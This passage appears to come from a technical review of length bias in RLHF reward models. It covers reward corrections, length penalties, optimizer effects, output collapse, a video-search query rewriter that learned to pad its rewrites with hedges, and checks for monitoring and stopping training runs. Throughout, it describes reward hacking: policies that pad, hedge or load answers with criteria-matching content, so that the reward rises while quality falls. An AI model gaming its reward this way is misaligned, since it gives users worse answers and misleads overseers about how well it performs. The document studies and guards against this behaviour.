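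| Reward model | Correlation before correction | After local regression | After removing the direction | Win rate, local regression | Win rate, removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
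| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After correction by local regression, all three Skywork models switched from favoring longer responses to favoring shorter ones, probably because the method fits one curve to responses from all prompts. On AlpacaEval, reward rose faster with length across the pooled responses than within a typical prompt, so subtracting the pooled trend overcorrected for length.

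On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, local regression instead increased the within-prompt correlation between reward and length. For the four newer reward models, the correlations rose from near zero (−0.024 to +0.030) to between +0.074 and +0.146. The fitted curve probably sloped downward, because harder problems get longer solutions and lower rewards. Subtracting a falling curve raises the scores of longer responses. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the share of selected solutions that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

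Removing the length direction worked better overall. It moved the AlpacaEval correlation toward zero for all five models and improved the selected responses for four of them. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose responses got worse, with a win rate of 46.2%, even though its within-prompt correlation almost vanished. A near-zero within-prompt correlation therefore does not guarantee better responses, even when it is measured on the relevant ones.

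The comparison between the two methods wasn't entirely neutral. Fein and Lamparth produced both the re-test and the direction-removal method, and they estimated the direction from long and short responses to the same prompt, which suits a within-prompt test. They ran local regression at its standard strength without tuning it for each reward model. It changed the AlpacaEval win rate by at most 1.8 percentage points, up or down.

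The re-test addresses two objections to the training run by covering five reward models instead of one and by replacing a hand-set penalty with two published corrections estimated from data. It doesn't address the objection that the policy was small, because no policy was trained and the responses came from an even smaller model. The researchers also didn't measure confidence or any other unwanted feature, so the re-test shows that audit results can mislead but not that bias substitution occurred. The direct evidence for substitution in a trained language model still comes mainly from one policy, one reward model and one penalty.

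### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none had made the measurements their second theorem requires. Some tracked length or refusals in the policy's responses, but none tracked confidence.

Quality fell in at least one setting for five of the works. Two are the corrections in the re-test, and the other three tested balanced data or the length term in DPO. In one of those three, Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT pairs by length, and the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On their RLCD dialogues, balancing hardly changed the correlation between reward and length (0.67 to 0.62), yet the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons with one trained on the original data. With the DPO length term, the win rate on a summarization task fell from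 about 56% to 45% at one setting of β, though this result comes from single training runs.

Another twelve works reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out a harmful shift. They include the product of experts, ODIN, FiMi-RM and the rewritten pairs of Kim and colleagues. The remaining thirteen, including SimPO and SamPO, either did not measure the policy's quality or could not separate the effect of the correction from the effects of other changes.

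The survey shows that we can infer little from a published gain in average quality about what else changed. It does not show that most corrections fail. Many of the twelve may have worked as intended, and the standard for a clean success is strict because it allows no shift in any other unwanted feature. A developer might reasonably accept a slightly more confident policy if its answers are clearly better.

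### Checks before use

The theorems and the experiments suggest a set of checks, listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

1. Fit and test the correction within prompts, using responses from the model that will be trained. Repeat the test on responses from another source, or with different raters, because a correction fitted to AI judgments may not suit human ones.
2. Compare the standard deviation of the rewards within prompts before and after the correction. If it halves and the training algorithm doesn't normalize rewards, halve β too. Otherwise, a change in the strength of the KL penalty could look like an effect of the correction.
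3. Select the best of 64 responses with the original reward and again with the corrected one, then do a short training run with each. Use the same starting model and several random seeds, since the four seeds at λ = 8 still left a wide range for TriviaQA accuracy.
4. Measure quality without the reward model. Include questions that the policy must answer in its own words, and have people rate a sample of open-ended responses.
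5. Track other features that the reward might favor. At a minimum, these are length, stated confidence and agreement with the user, but formatting, hedging and refusals are also worth tracking. For confidence, check whether it still separates right answers from wrong ones as well as whether the average has risen.
6. If quality falls, try a quarter, half and three-quarters of the correction. If one of these beats the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing credit for something useful, and the developer needs a different method.
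7. Repeat the short runs with a starting model from another family if the reward model will train more than one policy. In the impossibility proof, changing the reference model alone was enough to turn a success into a failure.

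## Limiting length during the reinforcement learning run

Sometimes no correction passes these checks. With a reranker, the preference for coverage that makes the reward useful also makes the outputs long. In these cases, the developer has to limit length during the run by adding a length penalty, strengthening the KL penalty, bounding the reward or changing the optimizer. A limit that is too strong also harms the policy. The heavy length penalty in the previous section lowered a policy's accuracy while its stated confidence rose slightly, and other runs have ended with policies that wrote almost nothing.

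### What to compare length with

A length penalty needs a standard for what counts as too long. One option is an absolute limit, which stays the same throughout training, though a single number rarely suits every prompt. Li and colleagues, who tested the length caps on math described earlier, give the example of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Its penalty is zero until an output comes within a set margin of the maximum length, and then rises steadily to 1. With a maximum of 400 tokens and a margin of 100, the penalty is 0 at 300 tokens, 0.5 at 350 and 1 at 400.

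A reference-based limit compares each output with a reference answer to the same prompt. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) divides the output's length by the reference's length and tolerates any ratio within a set range. Outside the range,

penalty = min(λ_short × shortfall + λ_long × excess, cap)

The shortfall is (lower limit − ratio) / lower limit, and the excess is (ratio − upper limit) / upper limit. If the range ran from 0.5 to 1.5, an output three times as long as its reference would have an excess of 1, and an output a quarter as long would have a shortfall of 0.5. The paper gives the shortfall the larger weight (0.45 or 0.40, depending on the dataset). This makes sense because a shortfall can never exceed 1, while an excess has no maximum. The method needs a reference for every training prompt, but the Thai study had only Chinese articles for its reinforcement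 learning stage.

Without references, the developer can set a length limit by comparing outputs with one another. A batch-relative limit uses all the outputs in a training batch, across many prompts. A group-relative limit uses only the outputs for the same prompt, so it leaves more room on prompts that need long answers. Both limits change when the policy's output lengths change.

### The Thai study's reward

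Su and colleagues used a batch-relative penalty as one of three safeguards around the reranker score:

s = reranker score − 0.20 × length penalty − 0.05 × repetition penalty

reward = gate × max(s, 0)

The gate is 1 if the title is mostly Thai, contains no Chinese characters and has little text in the Latin alphabet. Otherwise, the gate and the reward are both 0. The length penalty starts when a title exceeds 2.5 times the batch's median length and increases linearly up to 5 times the median. The repetition penalty starts when more than 15% of the title's four-token sequences are repeats.

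If each penalty is at most 1, the two together can subtract at most 0.25. That is small compared with the reranker's full range, but large compared with the differences between titles that all score around 0.98, so a length penalty of this size would matter a great deal late in training if it applied to many titles.

Su and colleagues compared training on this reward with three variants. All four runs started from the same SFT model and used the same Chinese articles. The first variant, the gate-only run, dropped the length and repetition penalties. The second replaced the batch-relative penalty with an absolute limit calculated from the source text. The third kept the reward but replaced GRPO with Dr. GRPO. A language-model judge then scored the titles from each run.

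| Run | Mean length in characters | Entities | Events | Factual consistency | Fluency | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 531.7 | 2.33 | 2.89 | 2.36 | 2.19 | 1.74 | 2.30 |
| Gate only | 866.6 | 1.78 | 2.17 | 1.78 | 1.58 | 1.22 | 1.70 |
| Absolute limit | 179.7 | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.39 | 1.19 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Dr. GRPO | 708.9 | 1.44 | 1.55 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.28 |

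Removing the two penalties added 335 characters and lowered every score, including those for entities and events, so the extra text did not improve coverage. The study removed both penalties at once, so it does not show how much each contributed.

The absolute limit brought length close to the references' average of 162.1 characters, but the titles lost much of their meaning. The titles that Su and colleagues examined often left out entities or event details. Fluency fell by a full point. Even the conciseness score was slightly lower than with all safeguards, probably because the judge also counted title style and formatting in that score. Su and colleagues suggest that the tight limit kept the policy from exploring ways to express the source's content in Thai.

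That explanation is plausible, but the table has no scores for the SFT model before reinforcement learning. Without them, we can't tell whether the limit prevented the policy from learning or damaged abilities it already had. The study also tested only one absolute limit. A looser one of perhaps 300 characters might have kept more of the meaning.

### The blind spot of a batch median

The safeguarded titles still averaged more than three times the length of the references. The formula for the length penalty may explain why, although this is an inference, because Su and colleagues do not report how often the penalty applied. The penalty depends only on a title's length divided by the batch median, so it stays the same if every title grows by the same factor.

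Suppose a batch contains titles of 120, 150, 160, 190 and 240 tokens. The median is 160, so the penalty starts at 400 and no title loses anything. Now suppose that every title becomes 3.3 times as long:

| | Lengths in tokens | Median | Penalty starts at | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 120, 150, 160, 190, 240 | 160 | 400 | 0 |
| Later in training | 396, 495, 528, 627, 792 | 528 | 1,320 | 0 |

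If the threshold had stayed at 400 and the full penalty at 800, the median title in the later batch would have lost 0.064 and the longest would have lost 0.196.

Titles can lengthen gradually. In any batch, a title 10% longer than the median incurs no penalty, so GRPO reinforces it if the reranker prefers it. After thirteen rounds of 10% growth, the typical title is about 3.5 times as long but has never come near the threshold. The penalty still discourages outliers, which may partly explain why the gate-only run produced longer titles.

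One remedy, which Su and colleagues did not test, would be to calculate the threshold from something training can't change, such as the average length of the reference titles in the small parallel dataset. At 2.5 times that average, the penalty would start at about 405 characters. This would leave the policy far more freedom than the absolute limit did while still stopping the drift.

### Length growth caused by the optimizer

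Some length growth may come from the optimizer instead of the reward. Standard GRPO averages its loss over each output's tokens, so the push on each token is the output's advantage divided by its length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that this penalizes long bad outputs less per token than short ones. If two bad outputs both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a push of −0.01 in a 100-token output but only −0.002 in a 500-token output. Bad outputs are therefore expected to grow longer. Among good outputs, the short ones get the stronger push per token.

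Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of by the output's length. It also stops dividing by the group's standard deviation, so the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on math problems, using a program to check the answers. Under GRPO, outputs kept getting longer even after the reward began improving more slowly. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made incorrect answers substantially shorter. They also found the division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, so switching from GRPO to PPO doesn't necessarily avoid the problem.

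Other experiments fit this account without proving it. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO's averaging and found that the model's incorrect answers were much longer than its correct ones.

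Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, dispute part of the explanation. A longer output has a larger denominator, but its numerator also sums over more tokens, so the division alone does not determine which output has the lower loss. They emphasize the token that ends the output. When an output has a negative advantage, the update makes all its tokens less probable, including the ending token, so the policy becomes less likely to stop at that point, with or without the division. Both accounts attribute the growth in length to bad outputs.

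As noted earlier, the reward seems to be the main cause of the padding in the Thai run with Dr. GRPO. But the optimizer clearly had an effect too, since changing it while holding the reward fixed lengthened the titles by a third and nearly halved their average score. Part of this effect may come from the settings, because removing the division by the standard deviation changes the size of the updates, and the study does not mention retuning the learning rate. Separating the effects of the reward and the optimizer would take two more runs, one with each optimizer, using a reward that does not favor length.

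Dr. GRPO may even worsen the effect of a length-biased reward. Suppose a group contains a 100-token output with an advantage of −1 and a 500-token output with an advantage of +1. GRPO divides each output's advantage by its length, so the pushes on its tokens add up to −1 and +1 respectively. Dr. GRPO omits this division, so the totals become −100 and +500, which strengthens the push toward the long, high-scoring output. *Cliff* uses undivided totals like these to derive its condition for length growth, the positive correlation between reward and length described earlier. Dr. GRPO's success on math with an answer checker therefore does not guarantee success with a learned reward.

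### A stronger KL penalty or a bounded reward

A stronger KL penalty reduces both padding and quality gains, but it can still help when training has gone past the point where quality peaks. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained Gemma2-2B with PPO against a preference reward model. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but improved the policy's win rate, as judged by another language model. Capping the reward had a similar effect.

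Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), bounds the reward smoothly:

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

Here r is the reward model's score for the policy's answer and r_ref is its score for an answer from the SFT model. The result is the predicted probability, under the Bradley-Terry formula, that the policy's answer beats the SFT model's. Increasing r − r_ref from 0 to 1 raises the reward by 0.23, but increasing it from 6 to 7 raises the reward by only about 0.0016. Padding therefore adds little reward once an answer scores well.

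Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other methods on AlpacaEval after one pass through the data. They measured length-adjusted win rates against the SFT model.

| Method | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| Reward rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

ODIN's failure contrasts sharply with the results in the original ODIN paper, and its outputs were the longest of all the methods tested. It is another corrected reward that did not hold up in a different training run. The table uses the final checkpoint of each run, so it exaggerates the difference between the methods' best policies. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint. PAR's main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so the exact stopping time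 matters less.

The effect was also smaller under GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to steadier training of the critic, a second model that predicts rewards in PPO but is absent from GRPO. GRPO's normalization probably also reduces the effect, because it scales even a gap of 0.0016 back up to full size. In the Thai study, the reranker's score was already bounded between 0 and 1, and the titles still got longer.

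### Multiplying instead of subtracting

Li and colleagues used the same kind of bounded reward in their chat experiments, and under plain GRPO the answers still doubled in length. Their remedy is group relative reward rescaling (GR3), which multiplies each reward by a length factor:

new reward = reward / (1 + α × length / group's mean length)

GR3 multiplies the reward by a length factor because a subtracted penalty lets brevity make up for poor quality. Suppose one output has a reward of 0.1 and is a fifth of the group's mean length, while another has a reward of 0.5 and is twice the mean. Subtracting 0.3 × length / mean gives the first output 0.04 and the second −0.10, so the worse output scores higher. With GR3 and α at 0.33, they get 0.09 and 0.30, which keeps the better output ahead. An output with zero reward stays at zero under GR3, however short it is.

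In Li and colleagues' tests, subtracting a length penalty from the reward quickly shortened outputs but lowered the task reward at every penalty strength they tried. Some earlier methods avoid this loss by penalizing only correct answers. A learned reward doesn't sharply separate correct from incorrect answers, so they tried penalizing only outputs that scored above a threshold. At every threshold they tried, the policy received less task reward than under plain GRPO and wrote shorter outputs than the original model normally did.

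GR3's protection depends on quality varying within the group. If every output has the same low reward, that reward is a common factor, and GRPO's normalization cancels it. The advantages then depend on length alone, as they would with a subtracted length penalty.

GR3 also measures length relative to the policy's own outputs, so the factor doesn't change when all of them lengthen together. But it has no free zone like the one in the Thai reward, so the shorter of two equally good outputs scores higher, however long both are.

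To choose α, the researchers consider a typical good output, one with the group's highest reward and average length, and require that its advantage not be negative. During a short trial at the start of training, they select the largest α that meets this condition in at least 99.9% of cases. They also drop groups in which every output has the maximum reward, because the condition fails there whenever lengths differ.

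This gave an α of 0.33 for math and code but only 0.00133 for chat. With the chat value, an output twice the mean length loses only about 0.0013 more reward than one of mean length. That difference is negligible early in training, when a one-point lead in the reward model's score adds 0.23 to the bounded reward. Later, when the bounded reward has flattened, another point adds about 0.0016, which is comparable to the length penalty. This may explain why answers under GR3 first grew longer and then shrank as the policy improved.

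The chat results cover two models trained on prompts from real users against a preference reward model. The AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length, unlike the Arena-Hard scores.

| Model | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
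| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

GR3 matched or beat GRPO on both benchmarks with answers about half as long. The Arena-Hard result is more striking because the judge could have favored GRPO's longer answers. On math, GR3 raised a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 52.4% to 60.1% and shortened its answers from 13,213 tokens to 7,923. GRPO reached 57.1% with 11,079 tokens.

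These are the strongest results for any length limit discussed here, but they come from the method's own developers, and language models judged the chat answers. Li and colleagues did not test GR3 with a reranker. In that setting, a factor weak enough to protect the highest-scoring title might also leave much of that title's extra length in place.

### Collapse into very short outputs

A policy can also become too brief. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained models to keep their position when a user presses them to change it. Their learned reward used a model that judges whether one text supports or contradicts another. In an early version with no minimum length, the policy settled on short, noncommittal replies, averaging under 60 tokens by step 400. These replies were so alike that their rewards barely differed, which gave GRPO little training signal.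 The researchers added a round of SFT beforehand and set the KL coefficient at 0.2, reporting that lower values led to collapse. The final models wrote replies of around 270 to 280 tokens.

The KL penalty can also cause output length to collapse. Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on four math problems that it could not solve. Every output got the same reward, so the advantages were zero and only the KL term remained. Outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because a short output has fewer tokens on which to differ from the reference model. A developer who raises β should therefore check that most groups still contain real differences in reward.

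A poorly scaled length penalty does the most harm on easy prompts. One method that Li and colleagues tested applies only to correct answers and measures how many standard deviations an answer is above the group's mean length. On easy problems the lengths are nearly equal, so the standard deviation is small. An answer 10 tokens over the mean is two standard deviations too long if the standard deviation is 5 tokens, but only 0.02 if it is 500. With the stronger of two settings, answers on MATH500 averaged 1,265 tokens and accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 87.2% under plain GRPO. On the harder AIME problems, answers still averaged 10,412 tokens. GR3 avoids the problem by dividing by the mean length, which doesn't approach zero when answers become similar in length.

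Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tracked collapse over entire training runs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on math with GRPO and gave correct answers a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity. In three of the five runs below, they also added a term, weighted 0.01 to 0.10, that made the reward for wrong answers depend on length. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, with average tokens in parentheses. The model started at 88.8% (5,553 tokens).

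| Step | No term, run 1 | No term, run 2 | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6% (4,678) | 87.8% (2,778) | 87.8% (2,879) | 88.0% (3,366) | 86.8% (3,874) |
| 800 | 87.0% (2,977) | 67.8% (970) | 65.4% (1,005) | 62.8% (832) | 82.8% (1,812) |
| 1,200 | 84.4% (2,255) | 59.6% (591) | 65.8% (901) | 61.8% (991) | 66.2% (1,453) |

At step 400, the second run used half as many tokens with almost the same accuracy, but by step 800 its accuracy had fallen by 20 points.

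Lee and colleagues blame the collapse mainly on penalizing wrong answers for length. When every answer in a group is wrong, length alone determines the advantages, however small the penalty. This mechanism is sound, but the runs are weak evidence for it. All three runs with the penalty collapsed, but so did one of the two without it. If half of all runs without the penalty collapse, three out of three would collapse by chance one time in eight. The formula they print for the experiment also has the opposite sign from their explanation, since it gives longer wrong answers a slightly higher reward. The brevity bonus on correct answers, which all five runs used, could explain every collapse.

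Their length penalty also addresses that bonus. It applies only to correct answers, depends on how their length compares with a moving average of the lengths of recent correct answers, and shrinks when accuracy falls. On MATH500 it cut tokens by 62% and kept accuracy close to the original model's. A developer using a learned reward could similarly weaken the length penalty whenever an independent measure of quality drops.

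On the same task, responses can grow or shrink during training depending on the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a policy trained with plain GRPO on final answers stopped writing out its reasoning, and its responses shrank almost to nothing. With an added reward for good reasoning steps but no length penalty, responses grew throughout training. Length stayed stable only when the reasoning reward and the length penalty were used together.

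## Monitoring a run for padding

A reward that favors length gives padded answers higher scores, so a length limit can fail without any sign in the reward curve. Scoring answers to fresh prompts with the same reward doesn't help, because a policy that has learned to pad will pad those answers too, and the reward will overrate them.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* followed four policies trained against AI judges that graded answers by lists of criteria. In every run, the training reward peaked at the final checkpoint or within one evaluation of it. In the two runs with a weak judge, quality scores from a stronger panel of judges had already stopped improving by then. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs, describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Developers therefore need measurements that don't come from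 the reward.

### A query rewriter that learned to hedge

In *CoRe*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), engineers at TikTok, describe how padding gradually appeared in a working product, the query rewriter they built for a large short-video search engine. When someone searches just after watching a video, a 7-billion-parameter language model rewrites the query to reflect that video. For example, it might turn "apple", typed after a phone review, into "apple iphone review".

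Nobody can say what the ideal rewrite is, so the reward came from the relevance model that the search engine already used to rank videos. The model scored each rewrite against videos that users often clicked, videos that users saw but ignored, and five random videos. If P, N and R are the average scores for these three groups, the reward was

reward = (P^1.1 / N) × (P / R)^0.05

For each search, the policy wrote 30 rewrites and was trained to prefer the two with the highest rewards to the two with the lowest. The method was a variant of DPO, but like GRPO, it favored the outputs that scored best among those for the same prompt. Generation stopped at 30 tokens even if the rewrite was unfinished.

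During a pilot, the average length of the rewrites grew slowly from week to week, and the share that hit the 30-token cap rose sharply. The reward measures were still improving. The engineers inspected the rewrites and found two causes.

The policy had learned to add hedging clauses that named several things the searcher might want, such as "apple iphone review or apple watch or apple laptop deals". The relevance model scored rewrites slightly higher when they shared words with a video, and the clicked videos covered more topics than the ignored ones. Naming more topics therefore raised P and left N almost unchanged. Similarly, the Thai study's reranker gave longer titles more reward because they covered more of the source.

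The other cause was the 30-token cap. The relevance model scored only the tokens within the cap, as it would in the live system. A rewrite that finished at 30 tokens got the same score as one that would have run to 80, if their first 30 tokens matched, so the reward did not favor rewrites that finished within the cap.

### A penalty of three percent

The engineers multiplied the reward by two factors, one for each cause:

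min(25 / L, 1)^0.05 × (0.98 if the rewrite hit the cap, otherwise 1)

L is the length in tokens. A rewrite that hits the cap at 30 tokens keeps (25/30)^0.05 × 0.98 = 0.991 × 0.98, or about 0.97 of its reward. Under the reward formula, hedging would still increase the reward if it raised P by more than about 2.6% without changing N or R. But a 3% deduction can determine which of 30 similar rewrites rank in the top two, which may be why such a small penalty had a large effect.

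To measure that effect, Wen and colleagues retrained the rewriter twice on the same week of data, once with the penalty and once without, and tested both versions on the following week's searches.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share that hit the cap | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Full reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| Relevance to clicked videos (P) | 0.374 | 0.394 |
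| Relevance to clicked videos relative to random ones (P / R) | 11.38 | 11.83 |
| Token entropy | 0.441 | 0.508 |
| Surprisal | 0.218 | 0.254 |

The rise in the full reward is weak evidence of better rewrites, because that reward includes the penalty. It rose by 1.3%, and fewer cut-offs alone would raise it by about 0.9%. The other two reward measures, which don't include the penalty, rose by 5% and 4%.

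These gains are hard to reconcile with the first cause. If hedging raised P, discouraging it should have lowered P, but P rose. The penalty may have led to rewrites that were shorter and more relevant, or the difference may be chance, since there was only one run of each kind. The drop in cut-offs is much larger and less likely to be chance, although 38% of rewrites still hit the cap.

### The release gate

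The rewriter went on retraining every week for more than five months, and an automatic gate decided whether each new version replaced the deployed one. The gate compared the two versions on searches from the week after the training data. The new version had to improve on all three reward measures in the table, and four stability measures had to stay within fixed bounds:

- average length
- the share of rewrites that hit the cap
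- token entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the ten likeliest next tokens
- surprisal, the average negative log probability that the policy gives to the tokens it writes

The gate accepted 16 of 20 candidates. It rejected one because the main reward fell and three because of stability measures alone. A gate that checked only rewards would have accepted those three.

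The three rejections may not have been further cases of padding. In each case the reward measures were nearly flat while at least one stability measure moved, and the problem did not return the following week. Wen and colleagues interpret these problems as harmless to the reward and specific to that week's data. Nobody tested whether the rejected versions would have made search worse. The pilot is stronger evidence for stability measures, because length and cut-offs revealed a fault that didn't show in the rewards.

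### What to track during a run

The same kind of check works within a single training run. At each checkpoint, the developer generates outputs for a fixed set of prompts and compares them with the starting model's outputs instead of the deployed version's.

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Length distribution | Steady growth, a few very long outputs, collapse into very short ones | Whether the added text is useful; filler that replaces content at the same length |
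| Cut-off rate | Growth that the cap hides from the average | Growth below the cap |
| Repeated n-grams (sequences of n tokens) | Loops and copied sentences | Reworded repetition, hedging and empty phrases |
| Token entropy | Narrowing toward stock phrasing | Whether the narrowing is harmful |
| Independent judge | Loss of quality, whatever the cause | Faults that the judge shares with the reward |

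When output length is capped, the average can hide most of the growth. Suppose half of a policy's outputs are 20 tokens and half are 28, for an average of 24. If the longer half would now run to 60 tokens but a cap stops them at 30, the average rises only to 25, while the cut-off rate jumps from zero to 50%. The median and 90th percentile are also worth plotting, against a fixed baseline.

Answer length is a more informative sign of padding on prompts that the model already handles well. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a study of large-scale training on reasoning problems, tracked simple questions that the model answered correctly on its first attempt. The model's answers to these questions kept getting longer as training continued, although there was little left to gain. When training with a learned reward, the developer could collect prompts to which the starting model already gives short answers that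 people rate highly, and track the length of the model's answers to them separately.

A high cut-off rate can also result from a low token cap rather than padding. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek, which takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English. Their cap of 1,024 tokens was too low, and about 90% of outputs were cut off. Because unfinished answers received no reward for correctness, the model learned only to finish and to use the right format. Measuring the starting model's cut-off rate under the same cap would reveal this problem before training begins.

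Repetition is hard to measure because longer texts naturally contain more repeats. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tried three measures of looping and found that all three mostly tracked length, so they had to withdraw a claim that one of their models looped 29 times less than the original. They now redefine or drop any measure whose correlation with length is 0.6 or more in either direction. Comparing outputs of similar length for the same prompt is a fairer test, but it would still miss the query rewriter's fault, since a list of different guesses repeats very little.

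Entropy often falls as a policy settles into a formula. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write stories that an AI judge graded against fixed criteria. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the starting model did not consistently improve. Entropy fell to 73% of its initial value, and the stories became more repetitive. When they instead added criteria gradually and compared stories in pairs, the model kept 93% of its initial entropy and wrote better stories.

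But entropy also falls when a policy becomes justifiably confident in a good answer, so a decline is a reason to read some outputs, not to stop the run immediately. The alarm should also trigger on unusually low values as well as unusually high ones. In the query rewriter, the more padded version had lower entropy and surprisal, so a developer who watched only for unusually high surprisal as a sign of breakdown would have thought that version was healthier.

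### A judge with different criteria

An independent judge is the only measure in the table that assesses quality directly. A different or stronger model is not enough to make the judge independent. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) evaluated policies with three frontier models from different companies, none of which had supplied the training reward. All three still graded answers by the same kind of written criteria as the training judge, so padding that met those criteria would have earned credit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) is stricter. It measures reward hacking as the gap between the training reward and a quality signal that shares neither the judge nor the criteria.

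*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows that giving judges a list of criteria can reverse their preference. The researchers compared answers from the medical policy they had trained with a strong judge with answers from the starting model. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers twice, once with each question's criteria and once without. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the criteria, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

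The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the criteria.

| | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the weight in the criteria went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a warning or a style of formatting, while less than 9% went to errors and other things it should avoid. The trained policy therefore gained reward by adding content and lost little when the additions were wrong or irrelevant.

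The same models judged both times, so the disagreement comes from their instructions. The instructions without criteria asked for a conciseness score and said that a long list with several errors should rate below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Judges with more neutral instructions might have been less severe, and no people compared the answers. On prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose criteria include more penalties, the overall rating dropped much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

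A simpler experiment by Motwani and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained story-writing models for 200 steps, each on a single criterion such as plot coherence. Performance on the trained criterion improved steadily, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Measuring only the trained criterion would have missed the decline.

The developer should therefore ask the judge which response is better overall, without showing it the reward's criteria, and have people check a sample of its choices. The developer also needs enough comparisons. Verma reports that one evaluation's ranking of models changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. Near an even split, a win rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points with 36 comparisons and about 2 with 500.

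### Stopping rules fixed in advance

It helps to set stopping conditions before training, because it is easy to find reasons to continue a run while the reward is rising. Kirouane and Petrocheilos set four: a collapse in entropy, responses longer than twice the baseline, a reward that rises while format failures also rise, and any part of the reward reaching its maximum early. None of them occurred, and the share of answers without the requested final line fell from 24.1% to 2.5%. Since this run was successful, the experiment could not test whether the conditions would detect a bad one.

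The four runs in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* allow a rough test of the length rule. The quality column gives the change in the overall rating without the criteria, on the 7-point scale.

| Run | Growth in average length | Change in quality | Longer than twice the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | 4.1 times | −2.26 | Yes |
| Medical, strong judge | 2.8 times | −0.95 | Yes |
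| Science, weak judge | 2.4 times | −1.65 | Yes |
| Science, strong judge | 1.6 times | −0.31 | No |

The rule would have stopped the three runs with the largest declines and let the one with the smallest decline finish. In the PrefBERT comparison described earlier, it would have stopped the run with the preference reward model, whose answers people rated worst, but not the run with PrefBERT.

Twice the baseline length is still an arbitrary threshold. It could end a run on hard problems that need longer answers, and it would never have stopped the query rewriter's run, because the cap was too tight for length to double. When the cap is tight, it works better to limit the share of responses that get cut off. The rule also needs a lower bound on length, since the audio-reasoning policy described earlier shrank its responses almost to nothing.

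Another kind of rule stops a run based on an outside quality score. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping after the score declines twice in a row and keeping the best checkpoint. In the paper's simulations, this rule stopped 99.3% of the runs that were exploiting the reward and 1.5% of the healthy ones. A fixed stopping point cut short 64.5% of the healthy runs, and waiting for the training loss to level off missed more than half of the exploiting ones. The near-perfect result depends heavily on the simulator, in which the score of every exploiting run clearly peaked and then declined, while the score of every healthy run kept rising apart from noise.

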